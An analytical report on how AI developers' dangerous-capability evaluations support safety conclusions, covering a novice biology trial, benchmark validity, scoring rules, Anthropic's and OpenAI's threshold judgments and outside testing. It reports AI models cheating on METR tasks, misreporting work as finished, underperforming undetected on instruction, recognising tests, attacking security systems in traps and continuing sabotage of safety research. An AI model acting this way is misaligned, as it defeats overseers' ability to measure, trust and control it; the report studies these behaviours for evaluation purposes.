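Ho and Berg thought that only physical experiments could settle much of this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large one that began soon afterwards. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together stood in for the process of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

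The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain that difference too (P = 0.059). They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

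The participants could use o3, which had scored twice the experts' average when SecureBio gave it the Virology Capabilities Test. Anyone who took that score as a measure of how much o3 helps beginners would have expected a large effect. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their results on this test, ProtocolQA and a benchmark about assembling DNA. When participants had to assemble DNA themselves, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

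The trial also showed that experts' guesses about where the obstacles lie were wrong in both directions. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models managed it. Two of the other tasks were much harder than expected. Developers rely on such guesses when they choose their tests.

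However, a null result from this trial is weak evidence of safety. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. And the models date from mid-2025, well before those in the 2026 reports. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst case.

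Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, also worked on STREAM and on the comparison of the three spring 2025 reports, so these criticisms are not fully independent. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial.

### What developers now argue

The 2023 reports offer little to compare because companies then published few tests for dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 already named a threat, a model that copies itself and gathers resources, and Google compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score with that of human experts.

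By 2026 the leading developers explain much more of the reasoning that connects a threat to a test. Anthropic assigns each of its biological tests to one of two threats: a model that helps people with basic training make known weapons, or a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines its capability thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. This gives a reason to link the threat to the ability, but it doesn't show whether any particular test measures that ability.

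OpenAI states its reasoning as a hypothesis. It supposes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and knowledge that nobody writes down. Four tests stand for that ability, and each has a reference level derived from experts:

| Test | Questions | Experts | Reference level | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
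| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | – | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI now uses the harder format of the virology test, which it did not use for o3, so Astra's score can be compared with the experts' scores.

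The table also gives reason to doubt the tests' convergent validity. All four are supposed to measure troubleshooting, yet Astra far exceeds the experts on the virology test and falls short of them on ProtocolQA. The tests may measure different abilities, or the groups of experts may not be comparable. Most of the reference levels are the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. In a group of 12, that is roughly the third-best score, so a different 12 experts might have produced quite different levels.

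Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no human baselines for its chemical and biological benchmarks. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder format, but the added scores still change the impression that the original chart gives.

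Outsiders have since provided a human baseline for the model in the 2026 set as well. SecureBio reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed every expert who had taken the virology test.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also write openly about the limits of their tests. Anthropic doubts that differences between models on one of its older biology tests would carry over to the real world. OpenAI concedes that several of its newer tests are less relevant to the threat than the work they represent, and says that setting a reference level for three of them is "difficult".

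### The Dyno Therapeutics tests

Anthropic's report on Opus 5 gives its fullest justifications for two tests of biological design, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. They are the RNA design task and the task on the shells of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

Anthropic gives a reason for each of the two tests, one of designing sequences and the other of predicting which shells will assemble. Designing sequences is an early step on many routes to a new biological weapon, so progress there could raise several risks at once. Predicting assembly would let a designer discard failures before going to the laboratory. Anthropic calls success on either test a "necessary but insufficient" sign of the wider capability.

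The RNA test has two reference levels, the 75th percentile and the best score among 57 people skilled in both machine learning and biology. Anthropic describes these people as the leading edge of the American job market. Opus 5 exceeded the 75th percentile on average, both in designing sequences and in predicting their properties. The shell test has no human baseline, and Anthropic does not explain why. Its reference level is the performance of ESM-2, a freely available model trained on protein sequences, when used in a simple way, and Opus 5 exceeded that level too.

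Several parts of this are well supported. Dyno has not published the sequences, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The RNA test used the same marking scheme for people and models. Anthropic has since found other measures that better separate the newest models, but it kept the reference levels on the original measures so that results stay comparable with earlier reports.

If an ability is "necessary but insufficient" for a danger, a test of that ability can show that a model is safe in that respect only when the model does badly. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous. Opus 5 did well, so these tests left the question open, and Anthropic relied on other evidence when it placed the model below its threshold for new weapons.

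Anthropic also does not show that a model must be good at sequence design to be dangerous. A team of biologists could use specialised design software and ask the language model for help with everything else. In that case, a low score would be weaker evidence of safety than the rationale suggests.

The choice of people raises a similar problem. The threat involves replacing a world-leading specialist over a whole project, but the baseline is what good job candidates can do in two or three hours. Anthropic also does not explain why the 75th percentile is the relevant level. With 57 people, the sample's 75th percentile could plausibly lie anywhere from the 64th to the 86th percentile of the wider group.

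The 24-hour protein design experiment comes closest to checking the short Dyno tests against outcomes. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on those tests but failed to finish the longer project, which Mythos 5 completed. This result counts against the idea that the short tests predict success in longer work, though three runs in total prove little.

OpenAI also uses a shell-prediction test from Dyno, under the same name, and its version differs in almost every detail:

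| | Anthropic's version | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Shells to predict | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Measured examples supplied | none in the condition that counts | 5,000 |
| Internet access | no | yes |
| What earns marks | telling working shells from failures | ranking shells by how well they assemble |
| Reference level | simple use of ESM-2 | 0.600, based on expert advice |
| Result | Opus 5 above the level | Astra below it, at 0.528 |

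Astra would also have passed a reference level of the kind that Anthropic chose, because simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288 in OpenAI's version. Astra had thousands of examples to learn from, which probably made that easier. A reader who saw only the last row might miss this and conclude that Opus 5 has a worrying ability that Astra lacks. The two companies name the same construct, but their results cannot be compared, and whether the ability counts as notable depends on the reference level.

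### Benchmarks of general ability

Anthropic's chapter on general capabilities lists about 40 benchmarks without such arguments. It groups them under headings such as "Real-world professional tasks" and "Long context", which name a construct but give no reason to think the tests measure it. A rationale like the one for the Dyno tests would have to explain, for instance, why searching old Treasury documents represents professional work.

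Weak arguments about what general benchmarks measure can also affect safety judgments, because Anthropic combines such benchmarks into an index and uses it to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. If the benchmarks mostly reward something other than research ability, the index could rise for reasons unrelated to that danger, or stay level while the danger grows.

### Scoring rules

In June 2026 the testing organisation METR ran its suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained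 the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and answers, because each scoring rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model completes without cheating, which an employer would want to know. But a model that could have done the task honestly gets no credit if it takes a shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model gets the required result by any means. That may interest someone who worries about models evading controls, but finding a hidden answer does not show that the model could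 have written the program.

Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR published all the figures but considered none of them a robust measurement. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend for its view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

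Refusals cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and declined to answer fully on another 16. Counting those 16 as errors gives 63%, well below the reference level of 80%. OpenAI counts them as correct, which gives 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions in its own testing, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's rule is the most cautious of the three, and printing both the 63% and 90% scores lets readers see its effect.

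A scoring rule can also reward knowledge of the test. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one did. The model was not supposed to know that, but some interim versions worked it out from the name of a software variable. If a correct answer meant choosing only that protein, a model that knew there was just one could have scored 20% by guessing, not far from the reference level of 30%. Astra scored zero, which may reflect how many proteins it chose more than its knowledge of biochemistry.

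### Verdicts on constructs, baselines and real use

Developers have partly adopted the recommendation to state what a test is meant to measure and argue that it does so. Anthropic and OpenAI do this for biology, stating limits and giving enough detail for readers to dispute their arguments. Google DeepMind's general policy starts with threats and reasons from them to the relevant abilities. There is no comparable evidence for Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI still argue that their tests are relevant more often than they check.

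OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted human baselines for some of their tests. OpenAI derives reference levels from experts' scores for all four of its tests of help for novices, but relies on expert opinion and simple computer baselines for its newer design tests. Anthropic has human scores for the virology and RNA tests but not for the shell test.

Developers have partly adopted the recommendation to check results against real use, but only just. Anthropic reports both simulated audits of Opus 5's behaviour and monitoring of its use inside the company. Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 on behaviour in the audits, while monitoring found that both models tried to get around restrictions at a similar, very low rate. For dangerous capabilities, developers still acknowledge the need for such checks more than they carry them out. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies might change its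 conclusion about biology, and Anthropic acknowledges that automated tests may not capture real research conditions, but neither company's account of its biological benchmarks compares a score with what people achieved in a laboratory.

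## Whether the results support the safety conclusion

A developer reports a dangerous-capability evaluation to support a conclusion, usually that the model has not crossed a capability threshold. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The model scored S on a test.
2. Any model with the dangerous capability could score at least D, and S is below D.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability, so it could not have done much better than S.

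If all three premises are true, the model has not crossed the threshold. Chance can undermine the first premise, a badly chosen test can undermine the second, and weak elicitation can undermine the third. A score above D removes the second premise. The model may still be harmless, since the test may leave out something the danger requires, but the developer needs another argument to show that.

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change a reader's mind:

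odds of danger after the test = odds before × P(result if dangerous) ÷ P(result if harmless)

Suppose a reader thinks a model is 50% likely to be dangerous, and suppose dangerous models fail the test 5% of the time and harmless ones 60%. A fail divides the odds of danger by 12, lowering the probability to about 8%, while a pass raises it to about 70%. If harmless models improve until they also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

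This is why McCaslin and colleagues wanted developers to state which results would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they had decided this before testing. A developer that waits until after testing to decide how to interpret its scores can usually find a reason to discount the inconvenient ones. None of the three spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues compared even partly met this criterion.

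### Stein-Perlman's charge

Stein-Perlman's complaint about weak elicitation was secondary. His main charge in 2025 was that companies published strong results, concluded that their models were safe enough, and did not explain how the conclusion followed. He went through the biology and cybersecurity claims of three developers:

| Claim | Results he examined | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: models are “on the cusp” of meaningfully helping novices | o3 near the ceiling of one test, and level with experts or well above them on three | Why o3 is still below the High threshold |
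| OpenAI, cyber: models do not succeed enough at professional-level hacking challenges | 70% for the Deep Research agent, without internet access | What score would be enough |
| Google DeepMind, biology: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably get users past the key obstacles | Six multiple-choice tests | Whether the model is weaker than an expert, or safe even if stronger |
| Google DeepMind, cyber: no dangerous capability | Low scores | Where the threshold lies |
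| Anthropic, biology: Claude Sonnet 4 is below the level of concern, though Claude Opus 4 may not be | Many scores, some with thresholds | What most thresholds mean, and which tests decide the matter |
| Anthropic, cyber: no dangerous capability in Opus 4 | 2 of 4 network challenges solved, up from none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Why this is too little to matter |

The charge is weakest for Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, where Stein-Perlman accepted that the scores were low enough to suggest safety, and strongest for OpenAI's biology tests, since all four results point towards danger. He noted that Anthropic had called one biology benchmark saturated in its report on Sonnet 3.7, meaning that models scored too high for the test to rule anything out. In its next report, Anthropic cited the same benchmark without repeating the warning.

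He did not claim that the models were dangerous, and he accepted that the companies might have good reasons they had not published. He also doubted that evaluation results had much effect on what companies did.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it took its biology results seriously and acted on them. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025, two months after the o3 report, because its models were approaching the High threshold. This doesn't explain why OpenAI judged o3 to be below that threshold.

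### Claude Opus 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for novel weapons (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

The scores alone do not lead to that conclusion. Opus 5 reached a reference level on four of Anthropic's five biological tests, including both Dyno tests, the ones meant to bear on novel weapons. On the RNA test it exceeded the lower of two levels but not the higher one, which was the best human score. It reached no level on the fifth test, which involved designing DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The lower level on that test required workable designs for all ten target viruses, and Opus 5 produced them for seven.

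Anthropic therefore argued that Opus 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold because Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it and Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in this field. The automated tests gave little support to the claim that Opus 5 was weaker, because the two models scored about the same and Opus 5 was sometimes slightly ahead. The argument relied heavily on the protein design experiment.

In that experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered a ranked set of 30. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. In one run, it dropped the requirement to avoid binding the second protein and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

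Three runs can't establish much. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. A model that finishes three quarters of such projects would still fail twice in a row one time in 16. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of Opus 5, but for this comparison it relied on one early version, whose results could easily underestimate the released model's ability. Anthropic also compares what the models delivered without reporting whether the proteins work.

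The ranking may well be correct, and other evidence supports it. Anthropic saw Opus 5 get stuck checking its own work on several other tasks, and the model fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on most measures when both had longer to work on the RNA task. The fault also matters for the threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist throughout a long project, because a specialist who went silent for the last eight hours of a one-day project would be of little use.

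The argument did not convince thezvi, who reviewed Anthropic's report in the newsletter post *Claude Opus 5*. In thezvi's view, the test should measure what a smart user can get out of the model, and no smart user would let it idle for eight hours without stepping in, changing the instructions or trying again. The effort settings may also have been too high. Opus 5 is cheaper and faster than Mythos 5, so a user can afford more attempts. thezvi was generally willing to judge Opus 5 by comparison with Mythos 5, provided someone had checked whether the lower price and higher speed changed the answer.

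A further problem is that Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) and no trials with human participants, on the grounds that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. The tests were partly meant to establish whether that was true. A company can't repeat every expensive trial for every model, and skipping some is reasonable when the new model is clearly weaker, but the cheaper tests had not shown that Opus 5 was.

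The ranking affected which safeguards each model received. Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, has extra classifiers that block advanced biological research. Opus 5 has the same biological protections as the older Opus 4.8, which target weapons and leave more research open. thezvi asked why Fable 5 needs the extra classifiers if Opus 5 does not.

Anthropic's chapter on these risks names no result that would have put Opus 5 over the CB-2 threshold. Reaching a reference level cannot have been enough, because the model did so on both Dyno tests. Anthropic does not say that beating the best human score on the RNA test would have been enough either. It calls the reference levels benchmarks of "notable capability", which seems to mean that Anthropic would consider such a score further without being committed to anything. Anthropic could easily have named a result that would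 reverse its conclusion. For example, it could have said that it would withdraw the ranking if the final version of Opus 5, told to limit its checking, completed the protein project in three runs out of five.

### How Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold

The comparison is no more reliable than the judgment on Mythos 5. In its report on that model, Anthropic calls the judgment “much less clear and obvious” than those on earlier models and places Mythos 5 near the threshold.

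The strongest single result suggesting that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

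Generalists finished first and second among the six teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. But this would happen by chance one time in five. All six teams also had the model, so the only evidence of how much it helped is the graders' estimate.

Anthropic also gave weight to the red-teamers' accounts and to the shell-prediction test. Several red-teamers said the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In two conditions of the test, the training data could mislead a model. Earlier models did worse when given these data, which Anthropic had taken as a sign of poor scientific judgment, but Mythos 5 was not misled.

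Anthropic cited two weaknesses as evidence that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. The company also thought that AI models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Anthropic had no way to check before release whether the model's biological designs would work.

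Those are sensible reasons, and Anthropic presented them alongside the opposing evidence, which is much of what Stein-Perlman had asked for. But an outsider cannot tell how much originality would have been enough, and the later report makes this harder to work out. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 in the conditions with misleading data, which had provided some of the best evidence for CB-2 capability, but Anthropic does not return to this result when it explains its conclusion. Opus 5 was not tested with the plant exercise or the red-teaming, which had provided the other main evidence.

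A model can also be dangerous without crossing the CB-2 threshold as Anthropic words it, so reporting only that Mythos 5 is below the threshold omits the more important finding. CB-2 requires a model to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this but could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts developing a novel weapon, and materially raise the team's chances of success. It rated the overall risk as low, but higher than for any previous model.

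### Automated research after the tests ran out

Anthropic has another threshold for models that could automate AI research. The company used to rely on a set of research tasks that a dangerous model would be expected to pass, so failing them was evidence that a model was below the threshold. Opus 5 beats the best human level on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic says the set no longer provides that evidence. For these tasks, the company has now addressed Stein-Perlman's earlier complaint that readers could not tell which tests counted.

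One of the two remaining failures shows how fragile such evidence can be. On a forecasting task, Opus 5 had an error of 5.68 and needed less than 5.3 to pass. Mythos 5 had an error of 4.51, and Claude Opus 4.7, an older and weaker model, had an error of 4.78. Because Opus 4.7 met the threshold, Opus 5's failure is a weak reason to conclude that it lacks the ability.

The threshold is more specific than the one for novel weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Anthropic looks for a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress and says it has not found one. The company has therefore stated what result would reverse its conclusion, but outsiders cannot check for that result because only part of the data is published.

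The evidence on whether the model could replace staff is mostly the staff's own experience of working with it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic supplemented this with examples from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. The report does not compare these rates with those of human engineers, who also claim to have tested things they have not. thezvi complained that Anthropic was now "going on vibes" for this threshold.

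### Astra's Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, a few days after getting new internal results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

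Under OpenAI's framework, either of two conditions is enough: the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert assessments. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. During the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

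These results support a conclusion more directly than any score below a threshold could. A model that breaks into a browser has shown the dangerous capability itself, whereas a low score is evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard enough and the task represents the danger. OpenAI can safely let a model attack a browser in a sealed environment, but Anthropic can't let one build a weapon to see whether it works, so the difference between the two companies' cases has as much to do with the subject as with their candour.

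OpenAI still had to use judgment, because it does not say how many systems count as "many". Its public account describes successes against one browser, Chrome's JavaScript engine and one operating system. A company determined to avoid the Critical label could have argued that this was not enough, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

The decision also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The delay and limits are an imperfect counterexample to Stein-Perlman's doubt that results affect what companies do. OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the evaluations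 were not the only pressure. Crossing the threshold also didn't prevent a release, since OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model two days after the announcement. A company can more easily admit to a dangerous capability if it can still sell the product.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these arguments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly (sandbagging) or behave unusually well. In the example with Bayes' rule, failing the test lowered the probability that the model was dangerous from 50% to 8%. If a dangerous model deliberately failed a fifth of the times it could have passed, its chance of failing would rise from 5% to 24%, and a failure would lower the probability of danger only to about 29%.

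If a model recognises that it is being tested, a capability result is distorted only if the model also holds back. A behaviour test is more vulnerable, because a model that suspects it is being checked may follow the rules for that reason alone. OpenAI built traps, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The score alone can't show whether Astra respects limits better or is better at spotting traps.

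If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100 tests, that is about 3%. This bound applies only to situations like those tested, however many times the developer repeats the test.

Six days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified that its measure of how often Astra thinks about being graded or monitored relies only on the model's written reasoning. The same document reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor did. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform in evaluations without being detected. A search of the written reasoning could therefore miss deliberate underperformance, although this result doesn't show that Astra underperforms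 on its own initiative.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 often recognised tests, though less often than some other recent models, and thought this was unlikely to have changed its main conclusions about the model's behaviour. It used real company code and working environments to make tests harder to recognise. Its monitoring found no sandbagging. According to thezvi, Anthropic checked 18 suspicious transcripts, and in 16 of them the model had seen a way to score more points but declined because it would have been cheating. Declining for that reason is innocent, but it still left the model with a lower score than it could have achieved.

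The problem directly affected the biology tests for Mythos 5. The helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the dangerous tasks. Anthropic thought the effect was too small to matter, but even a few remaining refusals weaken the third premise.

### The case for judgment

Companies can reasonably object to setting cut-offs in advance. Tests age quickly, and a cut-off fixed a year ago may no longer distinguish between models. Cut-offs can also mislead in either direction. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below the 0.80 level that two earlier models had reached. A rule applied mechanically would have counted this as reassuring, but Anthropic found that the model's answers were shorter and left out small steps that earned marks, and it did not treat the lower score as a sign of lower capability.

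Developers can also avoid the question by treating a threshold as crossed when they are unsure. If p is the probability that a model has the capability, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile when:

p × H > C

If the harm is 20 times the cost of acting, a developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%, without having to decide whether the model is probably dangerous. Anthropic reasons in roughly this way about known weapons. It says that nobody can be fully confident whether its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold, and it applies the protections anyway. thezvi, otherwise critical, thought it made sense to treat Opus 5 as having crossed every threshold that earlier models had. OpenAI followed the same principle in August, when it made its announcement before reaching a conclusion about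 Astra.

The defence works well when doubt leads to more protection, as when Anthropic added biology classifiers to Fable 5 despite judging the underlying model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It does less to justify leaving those classifiers off Opus 5. Anthropic expressed no comparable doubt about that model, although Opus 5 had scored about the same as Mythos 5 on the automated tests. By the same reasoning, the company needed to be quite confident that Opus 5 was weaker, and three runs of one experiment cannot provide much confidence. The extra classifiers also block legitimate biologists, and Anthropic may have considered that too great a drawback, but its report does not make that argument.

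A developer can list in advance the results that would normally change its mind and still use its judgment. If it has a reason to depart from the list, it can explain why, so that readers know when it has overridden its own rule.

### From GPT-4 to a verdict

In March 2023, readers of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 could question how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, but the card set no capability thresholds that they could dispute. OpenAI did not publish its framework until that December. The companies' reports now contain claims specific enough to dispute, which is a considerable change.

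Developers have partly adopted the recommendation to state which results would show that a capability is present or absent. OpenAI published its conditions for the Critical level before it classified Astra, and the experts' findings are directly relevant to those conditions. Anthropic states what would cross its threshold for automated research and keeps its biological reference levels constant across reports. For novel weapons, where the evidence is most evenly balanced, Anthropic does not state what result would reverse its conclusion.

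## Who outside the company tests, and on what terms

A developer that tests its own model also decides which results to publish and how to interpret them. Outsiders can check those decisions only as far as the developer allows. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, and it describes the outside tests separately. Readers learn very little from the term "external testing" because external testers range from contractors who spend two days attacking a model's safeguards to researchers with a company laptop and office space.

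### Five kinds of involvement

| Involvement | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hired experts probe the model | That a particular flaw or ability exists | That there are no others |
| Suppliers provide a test, which the developer runs | That someone else wrote the questions | That the developer ran the test well or reported every result |
| Outside bodies run their own tests | What the model does under conditions the developer did not choose | How the company uses the model, or how a later version behaves |
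| Reviewers check the developer's methods and conclusions | Whether the evidence presented supports the conclusion | Whether the company left out contrary evidence |
| Auditors examine internal records | Whether the company's claims match its records and practices | What lies in records they may not see |

The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which review how the developer did its own work, from robustness assessments, which test using independent methods.

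A developer that borrows a test keeps much of the control over it. The security company Irregular wrote CyScenarioBench from scratch and keeps it private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. But Anthropic ran only nine of the challenges on Opus 5 and gave no reason in its description for choosing those nine. Anthropic also adapted part of LinuxArena, a test of covert sabotage from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI.

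An outside tester's independence depends on who pays, who decides what it examines, how much access and time it has, and whether it may publish without permission. Good terms on one point do not make up for bad terms on another. For example, an unpaid tester who needs the company's approval to publish may be less useful to the public than a paid tester who does not.

Independence also doesn't make a test valid. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model beyond the test settings. This difficulty applies to outside evaluators as much as to the developer's own staff.

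### GPT-4 in 2023

Outside testing began before the calls for a science of evaluation. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk probe the model. It also let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, run its own tests. The team never had access to the final version. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), which might have revealed abilities that prompting did not. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since that launch.

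METR has published 14 more evaluation reports since, from August 2024 to September 2026. It produced 11 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. None of the 14 covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. There is also no report on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, although METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

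METR accepts no payment for this work, though it accepts access to models and the tokens to run them. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a company can still withdraw access from an evaluator it dislikes.

### Who tested the 2026 models

The evidence for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's report, and for the other models from their developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. OpenAI's answers concern GPT-5.5 rather than Astra, and xAI did not respond. A dash means there is no answer.

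| Model | Outside testers | Greatest access | Findings in the testers' own words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AI Security Institute; Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | Pre-release versions; for one set of tests, full written reasoning and no classifiers | Yes for the institute, no for the contractors |
| GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes; Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only or base model, with visible reasoning | In part: agreed excerpts and OpenAI's summaries |
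| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Model without safety filters | No: Google DeepMind's summaries |
| Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only or base model | – |
| Grok 4 series | – | – | – |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, chose its own tests for Opus 5, and Anthropic printed its findings verbatim. Anthropic's own summary concludes that Opus 5's cyber capabilities fall short of those of Mythos 5, but the institute found that the two models performed similarly. Both can be right, because Anthropic mostly tests how well models find and exploit software flaws, while the institute simulates attacks on whole networks with weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary would underestimate Opus 5's ability to attack small company networks.

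In one of the simulations, Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a network with basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. It could not complete an attack on an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had managed in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, since the 95% interval for 8 successes out of 10 is about 44% to 97%. The institute also pointed out that its networks have no active defenders.

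The institute also tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. One test started the model partway through a task in which the sabotage had already begun. Opus 5 actively continued it in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. But when the institute showed Opus 5 real sessions paired with imitations, the model correctly told them apart 95% of the time. The institute therefore would not assume that good behaviour in its tests meant good behaviour in real use.

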